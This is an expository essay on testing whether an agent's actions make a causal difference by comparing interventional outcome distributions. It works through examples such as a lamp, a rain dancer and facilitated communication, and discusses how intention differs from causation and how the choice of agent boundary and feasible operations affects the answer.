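# Testing whether an agent's actions make a causal difference by comparing interventional outcome distributions

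## The definition and the causal notation behind it

An agent makes a causal difference when what happens afterwards depends on which of its available actions it performs. For example, a person choosing whether to turn on a lamp can change the light in the room, but choosing whether to carry an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, makes this definition exact by comparing the probabilities of what follows when one action is fixed from outside with the probabilities when another action is fixed instead. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the agent's actions are causally relevant to the outcome.

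An agent here is anything that has a boundary with its surroundings and can do one thing or another at that boundary, such as a person, a bacterium, a thermostat or a computer program. An *operation*, or action, is anything the agent can do at the boundary. The *world state* is the condition of everything outside the boundary at a given time. Nobody can compare complete world states, so the comparison uses an *outcome variable*, a feature of the future world state such as whether a lamp is lit. It compares probabilities because an operation rarely determines the outcome. A treatment that raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 30% makes a difference, even though most patients who receive it stay ill.

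### Models and interventions

To say what would follow if an agent performed one operation rather than another, one needs a description of the mechanisms at work. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some random noise. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, write each variable as an assignment:

X_j := f_j(PA_j, N_j)

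Here PA_j stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of X_j, and N_j for its noise term. The noise terms must be independent of one another, and the arrows from causes to effects must not form a loop. The sign := means assignment, as in a programming language. The right side determines the left, so one cannot rearrange the formula like an equation. To generate a case from the model, one draws the noise terms, then computes each variable after its parents. Many repetitions give the *observational distribution*, the probabilities that hold when nobody interferes.

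The notation do(a) stands for an *intervention* that sets the operation to a. The intervention replaces the assignment that normally determines the operation with the constant a and leaves every other assignment unchanged. The probabilities of the outcome W in the altered model form the *interventional distribution*, P(W | do(a)). Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, illustrate the replacement with a logic circuit. Connecting a gate's output to ground forces that output to 0 whatever the gate's inputs are, while the rest of the circuit works as before. They defend changing only one mechanism by appeal to how people understand commands. For example, a child told to clean his face does not jump into a swimming pool, although that would also clean it.

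Real manipulations often affect more than the variable they target. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives conditions that a process must meet to count as an intervention on a variable X with respect to an outcome Y. The process must completely override the usual causes of X. It must not influence Y by a route that bypasses X, as when patients recover because they were given a pill and not because of the drug in it. It also must not have a cause that influences Y by such a route, or disturb the other causes of Y. These conditions don't require human involvement or intent, so a natural event can qualify as an intervention and a deliberate human act can fail to.

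### Seeing and doing

The interventional distribution P(W | do(a)) differs in general from P(W | a), the probabilities of the outcome among cases in which the operation happened to be a. Galles and Pearl explain the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs mostly in the dry seasons. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns it on can still expect the pavement to be wet, but can infer neither of these things, because the season did not cause the sprinkler to be on.

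In an example from Peters and colleagues, a quantity Y is the sum of two independent random terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Another variable, X, records Y with a small error of variance 0.1, like the needle of a gauge. Because X predicts Y very well, an observer who sees the needle at 2 should expect Y to be about 1.9. But an agent who only pushes the needle to 2 should still expect Y to be 0, because moving the needle doesn't change Y.

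This trap is easy to fall into with agents because they choose their operations in response to their surroundings. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about the second. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that freedom is not enough. Suppose an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure and then freely sets the dial of a barometer to match it. Storms will follow low settings of the dial, even though the dial does not cause them. Cutting the operation off from its usual causes, as do(a) represents, removes the false connection. If the operation and the outcome share no common cause, and the outcome does not influence the operation, then observing the operation and intervening to perform it give the same probabilities.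 Otherwise, an investigator has to experiment or adjust for the common causes.

### The definition

With this notation the definition takes one line. In context c, with a set A of feasible operations, an outcome variable W and a horizon h, the agent's operations at time t are causally relevant if A contains some a and a′ for which

P(W at t+h | do(a), c) ≠ P(W at t+h | do(a′), c)

The context c consists of circumstances already in place when the agent acts, such as an intact wire or a full fuel tank. The definition includes it because the effect of one cause often depends on the state of others. The set A contains only the operations the agent can actually carry out in that context. If A has only one member, there is nothing to compare it with, so that operation is causally irrelevant to every outcome. The horizon h is the time between the operation and the outcome. A claim of causal relevance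 that leaves out any of these four items is incomplete, because changing one of them can change whether the operations are relevant.

The inequality holds if any event has different probabilities under the two operations, so equal averages do not show that the action is irrelevant. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) point out in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that an intervention can make an outcome less uncertain without changing its average. Quantifying how far apart the distributions are requires a measure of distance.

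Operations are causally relevant if at least one pair of feasible operations gives different outcome distributions. A control panel with one live button and ninety-nine dead ones still gives its user causally relevant operations if pressing the live button has an effect that pressing a dead one lacks. Operations are causally irrelevant only if every feasible operation gives the same distribution. Galles and Pearl define "probabilistic causal irrelevance" in the same way. With Z held fixed, changing X between any two values leaves the probability of Y unchanged. In their version an intervention holds Z fixed, whereas c describes the circumstances the agent is in.

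The definition compares two forced operations with each other, not a forced operation with the undisturbed course of events. Another of Galles and Pearl's models, restated here in terms of an agent, shows why this matters. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, an undisturbed agent always chooses the operation that matches it, and a light goes on exactly when the two match. Undisturbed, the light always goes on. If either operation is forced, the light goes on with probability 0.5, because the operation no longer follows the coin. Interference therefore changes the outcome distribution, but both operations give the same distribution, so the definition counts them as irrelevant in a context c that leaves out the coin. If c includes how the coin fell, the matching operation always turns the light on and the other never does. Peters and colleagues list "some intervention changes the distribution from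 its undisturbed form" as equivalent to "two interventions give different distributions". The coin example is a counterexample, and the definition uses the second condition.

The definition and its notation concern what would happen if an operation were performed, regardless of who performs it or what actually happened. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call questions of this kind interventional. They distinguish them from counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case given what did happen. Answering counterfactual questions usually requires stronger assumptions that no data can check.

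### A lamp and a cut wire

Consider an agent with two operations, switch on and switch off, and take as the outcome variable whether a lamp is lit one second later. The wiring is sound but the bulb is unreliable, and it works on 90% of occasions. The model needs one assignment for the lamp: it is lit if the switch is on and the bulb works, and dark otherwise. Hence

P(lit | do(on)) = 0.9 and P(lit | do(off)) = 0

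The two distributions differ, so the operations are causally relevant to the lamp. If somebody cuts the wire, the assignment for the lamp becomes "dark" whatever the position of the switch, and both probabilities become 0. The operations are then no longer causally relevant, although the agent can still move the switch between the same two positions and may not have noticed any change. Causal relevance therefore depends on both the operations and the mechanism that connects them to the outcome, so inspecting the agent alone cannot reveal it.

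The state of the wire is part of the context. If the context does not specify whether the wire is intact, and the probability that it is intact is one half, then do(on) lights the lamp with probability 0.45 and do(off) with probability 0, so the operations count as relevant. Relevance also depends on the outcome variable. Suppose the agent turns the switch on every day at dusk, when a street lamp outside comes on by its own sensor. The switch and the street lamp are perfectly correlated in the records, but forcing the switch into either position does not change the probability that the street lamp is lit.

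### Where the definition comes from

The idea that one can change an effect by manipulating its cause has a long history in philosophy, and Woodward's version is closest to the one used here. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (Barbero and Sandu, 2018) sets out the three notions of cause that Woodward distinguishes. X is a *total cause* of Y if, for some values of the other variables, an intervention on X alone changes Y. It is a *direct cause* if an intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y, while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. It is a *contributing cause* if it affects Y along at least one path when the variables off that path stay fixed. Causal relevance as defined above corresponds to total cause. It depends only on an operation's net effect, through any number of intermediate steps, so it does not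 reflect influences that cancel exactly.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, uses "causal effect" to mean the interventional distribution. Peters and colleagues, who follow Pearl, say that X has a total causal effect on Y if the two are statistically dependent when X is randomized. They prove that this happens exactly when at least two settings of X give Y different distributions. The definition of causal relevance adds the agent, the context and the horizon to this condition.

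*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) introduces an agent who chooses freely among a set of available actions and attaches to each action a distribution P_a, the probabilities of what would follow from it. The actions themselves have no probabilities, because the decision-maker chooses them. Dawid shows that these distributions are all the information about the world that the decision requires. The decision-maker ranks them and performs the action with the best one. If all the distributions are the same, no preference about the outcome can favour one action over another. In Dawid's example, taking an umbrella doesn't change the probability of rain, and the choice matters only because it affects whether the person gets wet. Dawid doubts that such a problem is properly one of causality at all. In the terms used here, the operations are irrelevant to the rain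 but relevant to the state of the person's coat, provided that the coat lies outside the agent's boundary.

Writers on agency have also used this idea, but they disagree about how much of agency it captures. In a 2023 post from a series on the safety of advanced AI, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list "influence" as one of eight dimensions of agency. Their example is Mr Jones, whose sprinkler affects how green his grass grows. If the sprinkler broke, they say, he would have no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. But they understand agency as goal-directedness, and they consider adaptation the most important feature of a goal-directed agent. For example, Mr Jones waters the grass because watering makes it green, and he would probably stop if the grass no longer needed it.

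In the preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) defines agency as making a difference, rather than primarily in terms of goals, intentions or preferences. An agent makes a difference if at least two of its feasible policies, or rules for selecting operations, lead to measurably different futures outside the agent at the relevant horizon. An operation is feasible if the agent has enough resources to perform it, the outcome variable is a chosen feature of the final state, and the horizon is a number of steps. Tsiokos also separates agency from "agenthood", the existence of something stable enough to have a boundary and operations. The supporting calculations concern a small artificial world with finitely many states, and Tsiokos disclaims any conclusion about goals, consciousness or real organisms. They show that difference-making can be calculated and distinguished from mere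 persistence, but the claim that agency requires nothing more remains a proposal about what the word should mean.

The definition of causal relevance does not depend on who is right about this. It covers only the relevance of operations, and a full definition of agency may well require further conditions, such as the adaptation that MacDermott and colleagues emphasise. A thermostat that controls a heater satisfies the definition of causal relevance. So does a water tap, if one treats its open and closed positions as operations, though few people would call a tap an agent.

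## Why intending an outcome does not show that one causes it

An agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about, given its beliefs about what its action will do. Intention therefore depends on the agent's goals and beliefs, whereas causal relevance depends on how the world responds to the action. The two are easy to confuse because people often describe what someone did by what they meant to do. In the earlier example, cutting the wire to the lamp removes the effect of the switch but leaves the agent's intention unchanged. A guest and a thief who press the same working switch both light the room, even though their intentions differ.

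The intervention do(a) normally overrides the agent's intention, along with the other causes of the operation. If the intention affects the outcome only through the operation, P(W | do(a)) is therefore the same whatever the agent intended. People do not always meet this condition, because their faces and voices can reveal what they intend. If a card player's opponents respond to a nervous expression as well as to the bet, an investigator has to count the expression as part of the operation.

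Whether an agent intends an outcome and whether the agent causes it are separate facts, and all four combinations of the two occur. The case below in which a person turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*.

| | The operation changes the probability of the outcome | The operation does not change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intends the outcome | Someone presses a working switch to light a lamp | Someone dances to bring rain |
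| The agent does not intend the outcome | Someone turns on a light to read and alerts a burglar | Someone hums on a platform before a train arrives on time |

### The rain dancer

Suppose there are clouds on 30% of mornings. Rain follows on 80% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones, and dancing influences neither the clouds nor the rain. A dancer who wants rain dances on every cloudy morning and on no other. Over 1,000 days the dancer can expect to dance 300 times and to see rain after 240 of the dances. On the other 700 days it rains about 70 times. Hence

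P(rain | dance) = 0.8 and P(rain | no dance) = 0.1

To find out what dancing does, one has to force it regardless of the sky. The clouds stay as common as before, so the calculation, a simple case of a general adjustment formula, averages over cloudy and clear mornings in their usual proportions:

P(rain | do(dance)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

P(rain | do(no dance)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

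A person who danced every day would see about 310 rainy days in 1,000, and so would a person who never danced. Dancing still makes no difference when the context includes the sky, since the probability of rain on a cloudy morning is 0.8 with or without a dance.

Even a careful dancer can wrongly believe that dancing brings rain. If the dancer performs on every cloudy morning and never on a clear one, the results fit this belief as well as they fit the truth that the dance has no effect. Skipping the dance on some cloudy mornings, chosen by coin toss, would expose the error. But a dancer who wants rain and trusts the dance has a reason never to skip it. The intention helps produce the misleading correlation, because the dancer chooses when to dance with rain in mind.

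### Intention in the agent's own model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in terms of what an agent believes and wants. They start from the agent's *epistemic state*, which contains the causal models and circumstances the agent considers possible, the probability it gives to each before acting, and a utility, or numerical value, for each way things could turn out. They assume the agent maximises expected utility. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected none to do better.

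Intending an outcome is harder to define. The rough idea is that the agent would not have performed a if a had no influence on the outcome. To make this precise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that the agent does something else, a′, while the outcome variables O still take the values they would have had under a. The agent's reason for preferring a lay in O if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O as it would be under a

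for at least one a′ in a chosen reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect O if O satisfies this condition, or belongs to a larger set of variables that does, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. The larger set is for agents with several reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough, so guaranteeing one of them would not stop him. Requiring the set to be minimal keeps out by-products.

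An agent intends to bring about a particular outcome O = o if it intends to affect O, considers o possible under action a, and considers no other possible value better. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

The rain dancer meets all these conditions. Suppose the dancer believes that dancing on a cloudy morning raises the probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8, values rain at 10, and subtracts 1 for the effort of dancing. To the dancer, dancing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and staying at home is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the probability of rain were also 0.8 without a dance, staying at home would be worth 8, and the dancer would have no reason to dance. The dancer also considers rain possible and prefers it to dry weather, and so intends to bring it about. None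 of this uses the true probability of rain without a dance. In fact, the probability of rain on a cloudy day is 0.8 with or without a dance, so staying at home is worth 8 and the effort is wasted.

An agent's intentions also depend on how the agent divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that an agent can divert onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop before killing five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, the agent who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, the agent intends the death. They consider the second model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death. Pulling the lever has the same effect on the trolley in either case.

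In the same paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the difference an agent makes separately, as an ingredient of blame. They subtract the probability of the outcome under an alternative action from its probability under the action performed, and count a negative result as zero. These probabilities can differ from the agent's own. For a doctor who prescribed a harmful drug without reading the warnings, they would use the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading them.

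Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work to define *intentionally causing* an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

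Their full definition allows for several outcomes at once, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does, and for chance. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the noise terms, which together with the agent's policy determines everything that happens. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that, although it is what the spy wanted. Formally, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if there is an alternative policy π′, a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, with e among those for O, such that

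expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, to its value under π

and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

The dancer can satisfy this definition too. Suppose that, in the dancer's model, it rains on 10% of cloudy mornings with or without a dance, rains on 70% only after a dance, and stays dry on 20% either way. Guaranteeing rain on the 70% raises the value of staying at home from 1 to 8, more than the 7 from dancing. The other mornings add nothing, so the minimal set leaves them out. According to the dancer's model, then, the dancer intentionally causes rain on the mornings when it rains only because of the dance.

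Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. This means, roughly, that both occurred and that the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had decided otherwise. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues count this as an advantage over Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. They illustrate it with a content recommender that gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot bring about. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" only in that case, because it is the best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch only when its choice of content makes the difference.

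But Ward and colleagues' theorem concerns causation in the agent's subjective model, which is the world as the agent represents it. If one applies the same definition to the true model of the weather, where every morning turns out the same with or without a dance, the dancer does not intentionally cause rain on any morning. Ward and colleagues accept this dependence on belief. They aim to meet a requirement from Hal Ashton's work on legal definitions of intent for algorithms, that intent must not depend on success.

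An intention therefore supports a claim about effects only if we also assume that the agent's model of the connection is right. This assumption is often reasonable. Someone who has used a light switch thousands of times, at all hours and for all sorts of reasons, has seen what happens in both positions. The dancer may have practised for as long without ever comparing what happens with and without the dance.

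### When people misjudge who caused what

The best-documented case of mistaken authorship is *facilitated communication*, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who points to letters on a keyboard. Many facilitators and families have believed that the resulting text, often in full sentences, comes from the disabled person. To test this, researchers give the facilitator and the disabled person different information and check whose information the text matches.

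Wheeler and colleagues tested facilitated communication in 1993 at a centre in Schenectady, New York, with 12 autistic participants and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, describes the design. In some trials only the participant saw a picture. In others the facilitator also saw one, either the same or different. A screen hid the participant's picture from the facilitator. Judges found no clear correct response to the participant's picture in 180 trials, a count that presumably leaves out the trials with identical pictures. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) note in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* that the pairs typed the right name only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture,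 according to the study's abstract, which SUNY Cortland reproduces.

Saloviita and colleagues tested 11 children, all the regular users in two schools in a Finnish city. When the facilitator knew the right answer, the pairs typed it in 81 of 100 cases. When the facilitator didn't know it, they typed a correct or partly correct answer in 3 of 190. In one task the child and the facilitator read different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. The researchers also turned the keyboard face down while the facilitator's eyes were closed. Two children turned it back over, and the other pairs kept typing on the blank side.

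Defenders of the method object that tests make users anxious and that users may struggle to find a particular word on demand. To meet these objections, Saloviita and colleagues had the school's own speech therapist run the sessions in familiar rooms without screens, and they accepted approximate answers. Neither anxiety nor trouble finding words explains why so many wrong answers matched what the facilitator had seen. A more recent challenge is *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, which found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing. However, its methods cannot separate the two contributions sentence by sentence, and it does not conclude that the content comes from the user. The controlled tests are much stronger evidence on the narrower question of who determines the answer when only one person knows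 it, because the researchers set what each person knew.

The facilitators appear to have been sincere. Their movements determined the text without their intending to write it, and they credited the result to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller that produced a similar mistake in college students. Each student tried to sense a partner's unconscious finger movements and answer easy questions for the partner by pressing "yes" or "no". The partner, who was the experimenters' assistant, could not hear the questions. The students still answered 87% correctly, and they attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the partner.

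Wegner and Wheatley's main experiment looked for the opposite error, in which people feel they intended something another person did. Each of 51 students sat across from an assistant posing as a fellow student. Both rested their fingertips on a board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects. About every 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signalled that it was time to stop. The student then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The student also heard words, some of which named objects in the picture. On four trials the assistant, following secret instructions, forced the cursor to stop on the named object. The student heard the name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

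The students gave these forced stops an average rating of 52, close to the 56 they gave to stops that the assistant had left to them. Their ratings were higher when they heard the object's name 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. When the students were free to stop anywhere, hearing an object's name did not bring the cursor significantly closer to it, so the students probably did not help to produce the forced stops. The evidence for the effect of timing is weak, because the assistant could not always force the stop. This left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students supplied all four. The students also rated how far they had intended the stop, not how far they had caused it. The experiment therefore suggests that people can be wrong even about having intended something, which is a further reason for caution.

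Wegner and Wheatley propose that people feel they have willed an event when a thought comes shortly before it, matches it, and has no obvious rival as its cause. None of these cues involves comparing what happens under one operation with what happens under another. More radically, they conclude that conscious thoughts only preview actions, while unconscious processes produce them. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Wegner's findings do not establish this. Conscious intentions could normally cause actions even if the feeling of agency sometimes misleads. But that dispute is about what causes the operation, and the argument here depends only on the feeling being unreliable evidence of what the operation causes.

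Studies of judged control also suggest that people can believe they are causing an outcome they do not affect. Suppose a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a person presses a button. Pressing has no effect, but someone who presses every time will see the light come on after three presses out of four. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1965 study by Jenkins and Ward in which more frequent success alone strengthened people's impression that they were causing it. They also cite a 1979 study by Alloy and Abramson in which depressed students were less likely than non-depressed students to overestimate their control over successful outcomes. Wegner and Wheatley propose that depressed people think of success less often, so a success less often matches a thought they have just had. If they are right, thinking of an outcome inflates the impression of controlling it, and anyone who consciously intends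 an outcome is thinking of it.

### Failed attempts and paralysis

Philosophers have long explained agency through intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "standard conception", derived from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar performs an action because turning on the light was intentional. An agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally. A related account, the "standard theory", adds that an action is intentional if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions both make sense of it and cause it in the right way. Neither account requires the agent to achieve the goal or even make it more likely. Someone who dances to bring rain acts on purpose and for a reason, and it would be odd to deny that they are exercising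 agency.

Part of the oddity disappears when one separates unlucky attempts from futile ones. Buying a lottery ticket raises the probability of winning above zero, so it meets the definition of causal relevance even though most tickets lose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that "hopes" often fits similar cases better than "intends". The rain dance is futile and does not meet the definition, even on days when rain follows.

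Someone who thinks agency requires causal relevance can reply that even a futile attempt usually changes something nearer. A rain dancer stirs up dust, and a person who presses a dead switch still moves it. An operation is relevant or irrelevant only to a particular outcome variable, so the dancer can have agency over the dust and none over the rain. This describes most failed attempts fairly, but it makes the condition very easy to meet, since anything that moves displaces some air. The reply also depends on where the agent's boundary lies. If the boundary encloses the whole body, a raised arm is not itself a change in the world, and only its effects on other things count.

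Total paralysis removes these nearer effects. A patient who wakes up unable to move any muscle, and does not yet know it, might try to raise an arm. If the boundary is the skin, trying and not trying give practically the same distribution over everything outside it. The patient has no operations that matter, and perhaps none to choose between, but still seems to be doing something.

*Volitionists* accept that appearance. They hold that acts of will, such as choosing or trying, are the source of all action and are themselves acts, whatever causes them or follows from them. A common objection is that this assumes what a theory of agency should explain, namely how an agent exercises control. But one can credit the patient with agency without accepting volitionism. The paralysed patient can still make decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mele argues within the standard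 theory that making a decision is an action, because the person who makes it intends to settle a practical question.

It is more natural to treat causal relevance as a condition of agency over particular outcomes, and to accept that a being can be an agent without influencing anything outside its body. If doctors connected electrodes that detected the patient's attempts to raise the arm and moved a cursor in response, those attempts would become causally relevant to the cursor, but what the patient was able to intend would not change. One could keep causal relevance as a condition of agency in general by drawing the boundary around the patient's decision-making, so that the rest of the brain counts as part of the world and trying to raise the arm changes something outside the boundary. But a boundary chosen for this purpose would guarantee the answer it was supposed to test.

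### Deviant causal chains

An agent can intend an outcome and cause it without bringing it about intentionally. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew plans to kill his uncle and drives to the uncle's house. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew intended his uncle's death and his driving caused it, but he did not kill him intentionally. In an example from Davidson, a climber wants to escape the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. Philosophers call these sequences *deviant causal chains*. To exclude them, the standard theory requires an intention to cause the action "in the right way". Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out that phrase. Others have since proposed solutions, but the problem remains the theory's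 most persistent one.

Under the formal definitions, whether the agent intended the outcome in each example depends on what he believed and could do at the time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the nephew did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he thought the man was very unlikely to be his uncle and would have preferred to miss him. Ward and colleagues represent the pedestrian and the uncle as two people in the nephew's model and as one person in the true model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also argue that the climber did not intend to let go, because he had no alternative when his grip failed.

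Comparing interventional distributions cannot pick out these cases. The climber's case goes wrong between the intention and the movement, and an intervention on the movement overrides whatever caused it. Forcing the hand open has the same consequences for the other man whether the climber would otherwise have let go deliberately or lost his grip. In the nephew's case, the coincidence comes after the decision to drive. If the context includes the uncle walking along that road, his death is an effect of the driving like any other in the comparison. Deciding whether either man killed intentionally also requires knowing what he believed and how his intention led to his movements, which the interventional distributions don't include.

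## Choosing the boundary, the operations and the baseline

Before comparing any distributions, an investigator has to decide where the agent ends, which operations it could have performed, and which operation or policy to use as the *baseline* to compare the others against. Each of these choices can change the result.

### Where the agent ends

An agent often has more than one reasonable boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone who feels their way with a stick uses it much like part of the arm. If the boundary includes the stick, tapping the kerb is an operation. If the boundary is the skin, the operation is moving the hand, and the stick's movement is already an effect on the world.

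The same question arises with software. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning program that uses a neural network to process its observations. The boundary could enclose the whole network and the program's random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Jiang showed that several standard quantities, including which policy is best, depend on where one draws the boundary.

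A narrow boundary is useful when an investigator wants to know what the decision-making part contributes. A wide one is useful when the agent's parts always work together, and it prevents the agent's effects on its own equipment from counting as effects on the world. For example, if a thermostat switches a heater and the boundary encloses only the thermostat, whether the heater runs is an outcome. If the boundary encloses the heater too, only effects on the room and beyond count. If the heater runs out of fuel, the agent's operations no longer affect the room's temperature under either boundary, but the reasons differ. The thermostat alone still has two operations, opening and closing its switch, but neither warms the room. The thermostat and heater together have lost the operation of giving off heat.

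Tsiokos adds that what is inside the boundary should be able to last. In Tsiokos's artificial world, an agent moves around a ring, noise can damage it, and repairs use up a limited budget. Tsiokos calculates the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has an action within its budget that is certain to keep it in the set. When actions use up the budget and repair is unavailable, no such states exist. This standard is too strict for real organisms because it rules out any action with even a tiny chance of a bad result. Still, it is sensible to require that the agent last, since an agent that falls apart after one step has no later operations to compare.

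The investigator has to use the same boundary for every operation in the comparison. Otherwise a change inside the agent could count as an effect on the world under one operation but not under another.

### Whether the choice makes the result arbitrary

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency itself depends on such choices. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and take four conditions for it largely from work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

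The stick is an example of choosing a boundary. Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires choosing a set of causal variables, and a method for finding agents in a causal model can find an agent with one set and none with another. Deciding whether a system has goals requires a further principle, because every system's behaviour fits some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives a different response to each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

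Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. They make a good case that any claim about agency should come with a stated frame. But they also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Some frames are much more useful than others for predicting and explaining what happens. For example, a boundary around half a thermostat and a passing cloud wouldn't help anyone make predictions. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame.

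Causal relevance requires only part of such a frame, because its definition does not mention goals or adaptation. Investigators need to agree on the variables, how to measure them and how to set the ones they intervene on. The answer then does not depend on who is asking, because anyone who carries out the same intervention in the same context will draw outcomes from the same distribution. Someone who measures brightness beside the lamp may get a different answer from someone who measures it in the next room, because they are asking about different variables.

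### Which operations are feasible

The investigator should describe operations by what happens at the boundary, not by their results. Someone in front of a locked safe can turn the dial to any sequence of numbers, so dialling a particular sequence is an operation, while opening the safe is an outcome. If the investigator lists opening the safe as an operation, intervening to make it happen will change whether the safe is open, regardless of what the person can do. Feasibility doesn't require knowledge, since the person can dial the right sequence without knowing that it is right. The operations are therefore causally relevant to the safe even though the person has little practical control over it.

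The description of an operation also has to be specific. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) point out that a city can reduce the traffic on a road by imposing a low speed limit or by offering more public transport. The speed limit may send drivers onto other roads, while public transport would not. "Reducing the traffic" therefore covers at least two operations with different consequences.

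Costs can rule out an operation that would otherwise be available. Tsiokos gives each action a cost c(a) and each state a budget r(s), and counts an action as feasible if

c(a) ≤ r(s)

The actions in a sequence must not use more than the initial budget in total. Tsiokos notes that this rule can be too strict or too loose when the budget changes during the sequence. Suppose a robot has 5 units of charge, opening a door uses 6, and resting for one step restores 1. The robot can rest and then open the door, but the rule excludes this sequence. If instead the battery leaks 1 unit after each step, the rule allows an action that uses 2 units followed by one that uses 3, even though only 2 units remain after the first action and the leak.

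We can reasonably count an operation as feasible when the agent's own mechanism could carry it out in that context if something set it to do so, even if the agent is certain not to perform it. For example, a working thermostat always closes its switch when the room is cold. If only that operation counted as feasible, there would be nothing to compare it with, and the more reliable a thermostat was, the less difference it would seem to make. But if every imaginable operation counted, a person's operations would be relevant to the weather, because we can imagine people who control it.

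Tsiokos uses two control tests to catch mistakes in the list of operations. Both measure *empowerment*, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's operations can transmit to the outcome variable. One test uses a system whose state changes over time but which always has only one available action. Because it cannot choose between actions, its empowerment is 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps.

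In the other test, an external timetable determines the next state of the world, so the agent's actions have no effect. If the model treats the timetable as part of the agent's surroundings, all the actions lead to the same distribution and empowerment is 0. If the model wrongly treats the timetable as the agent's choice, empowerment is 1 bit, because one can then tell from the outcome which of two possible "actions" occurred. An investigator would make the same mistake by counting the running of the nine o'clock train as an operation of a passenger waiting for it.

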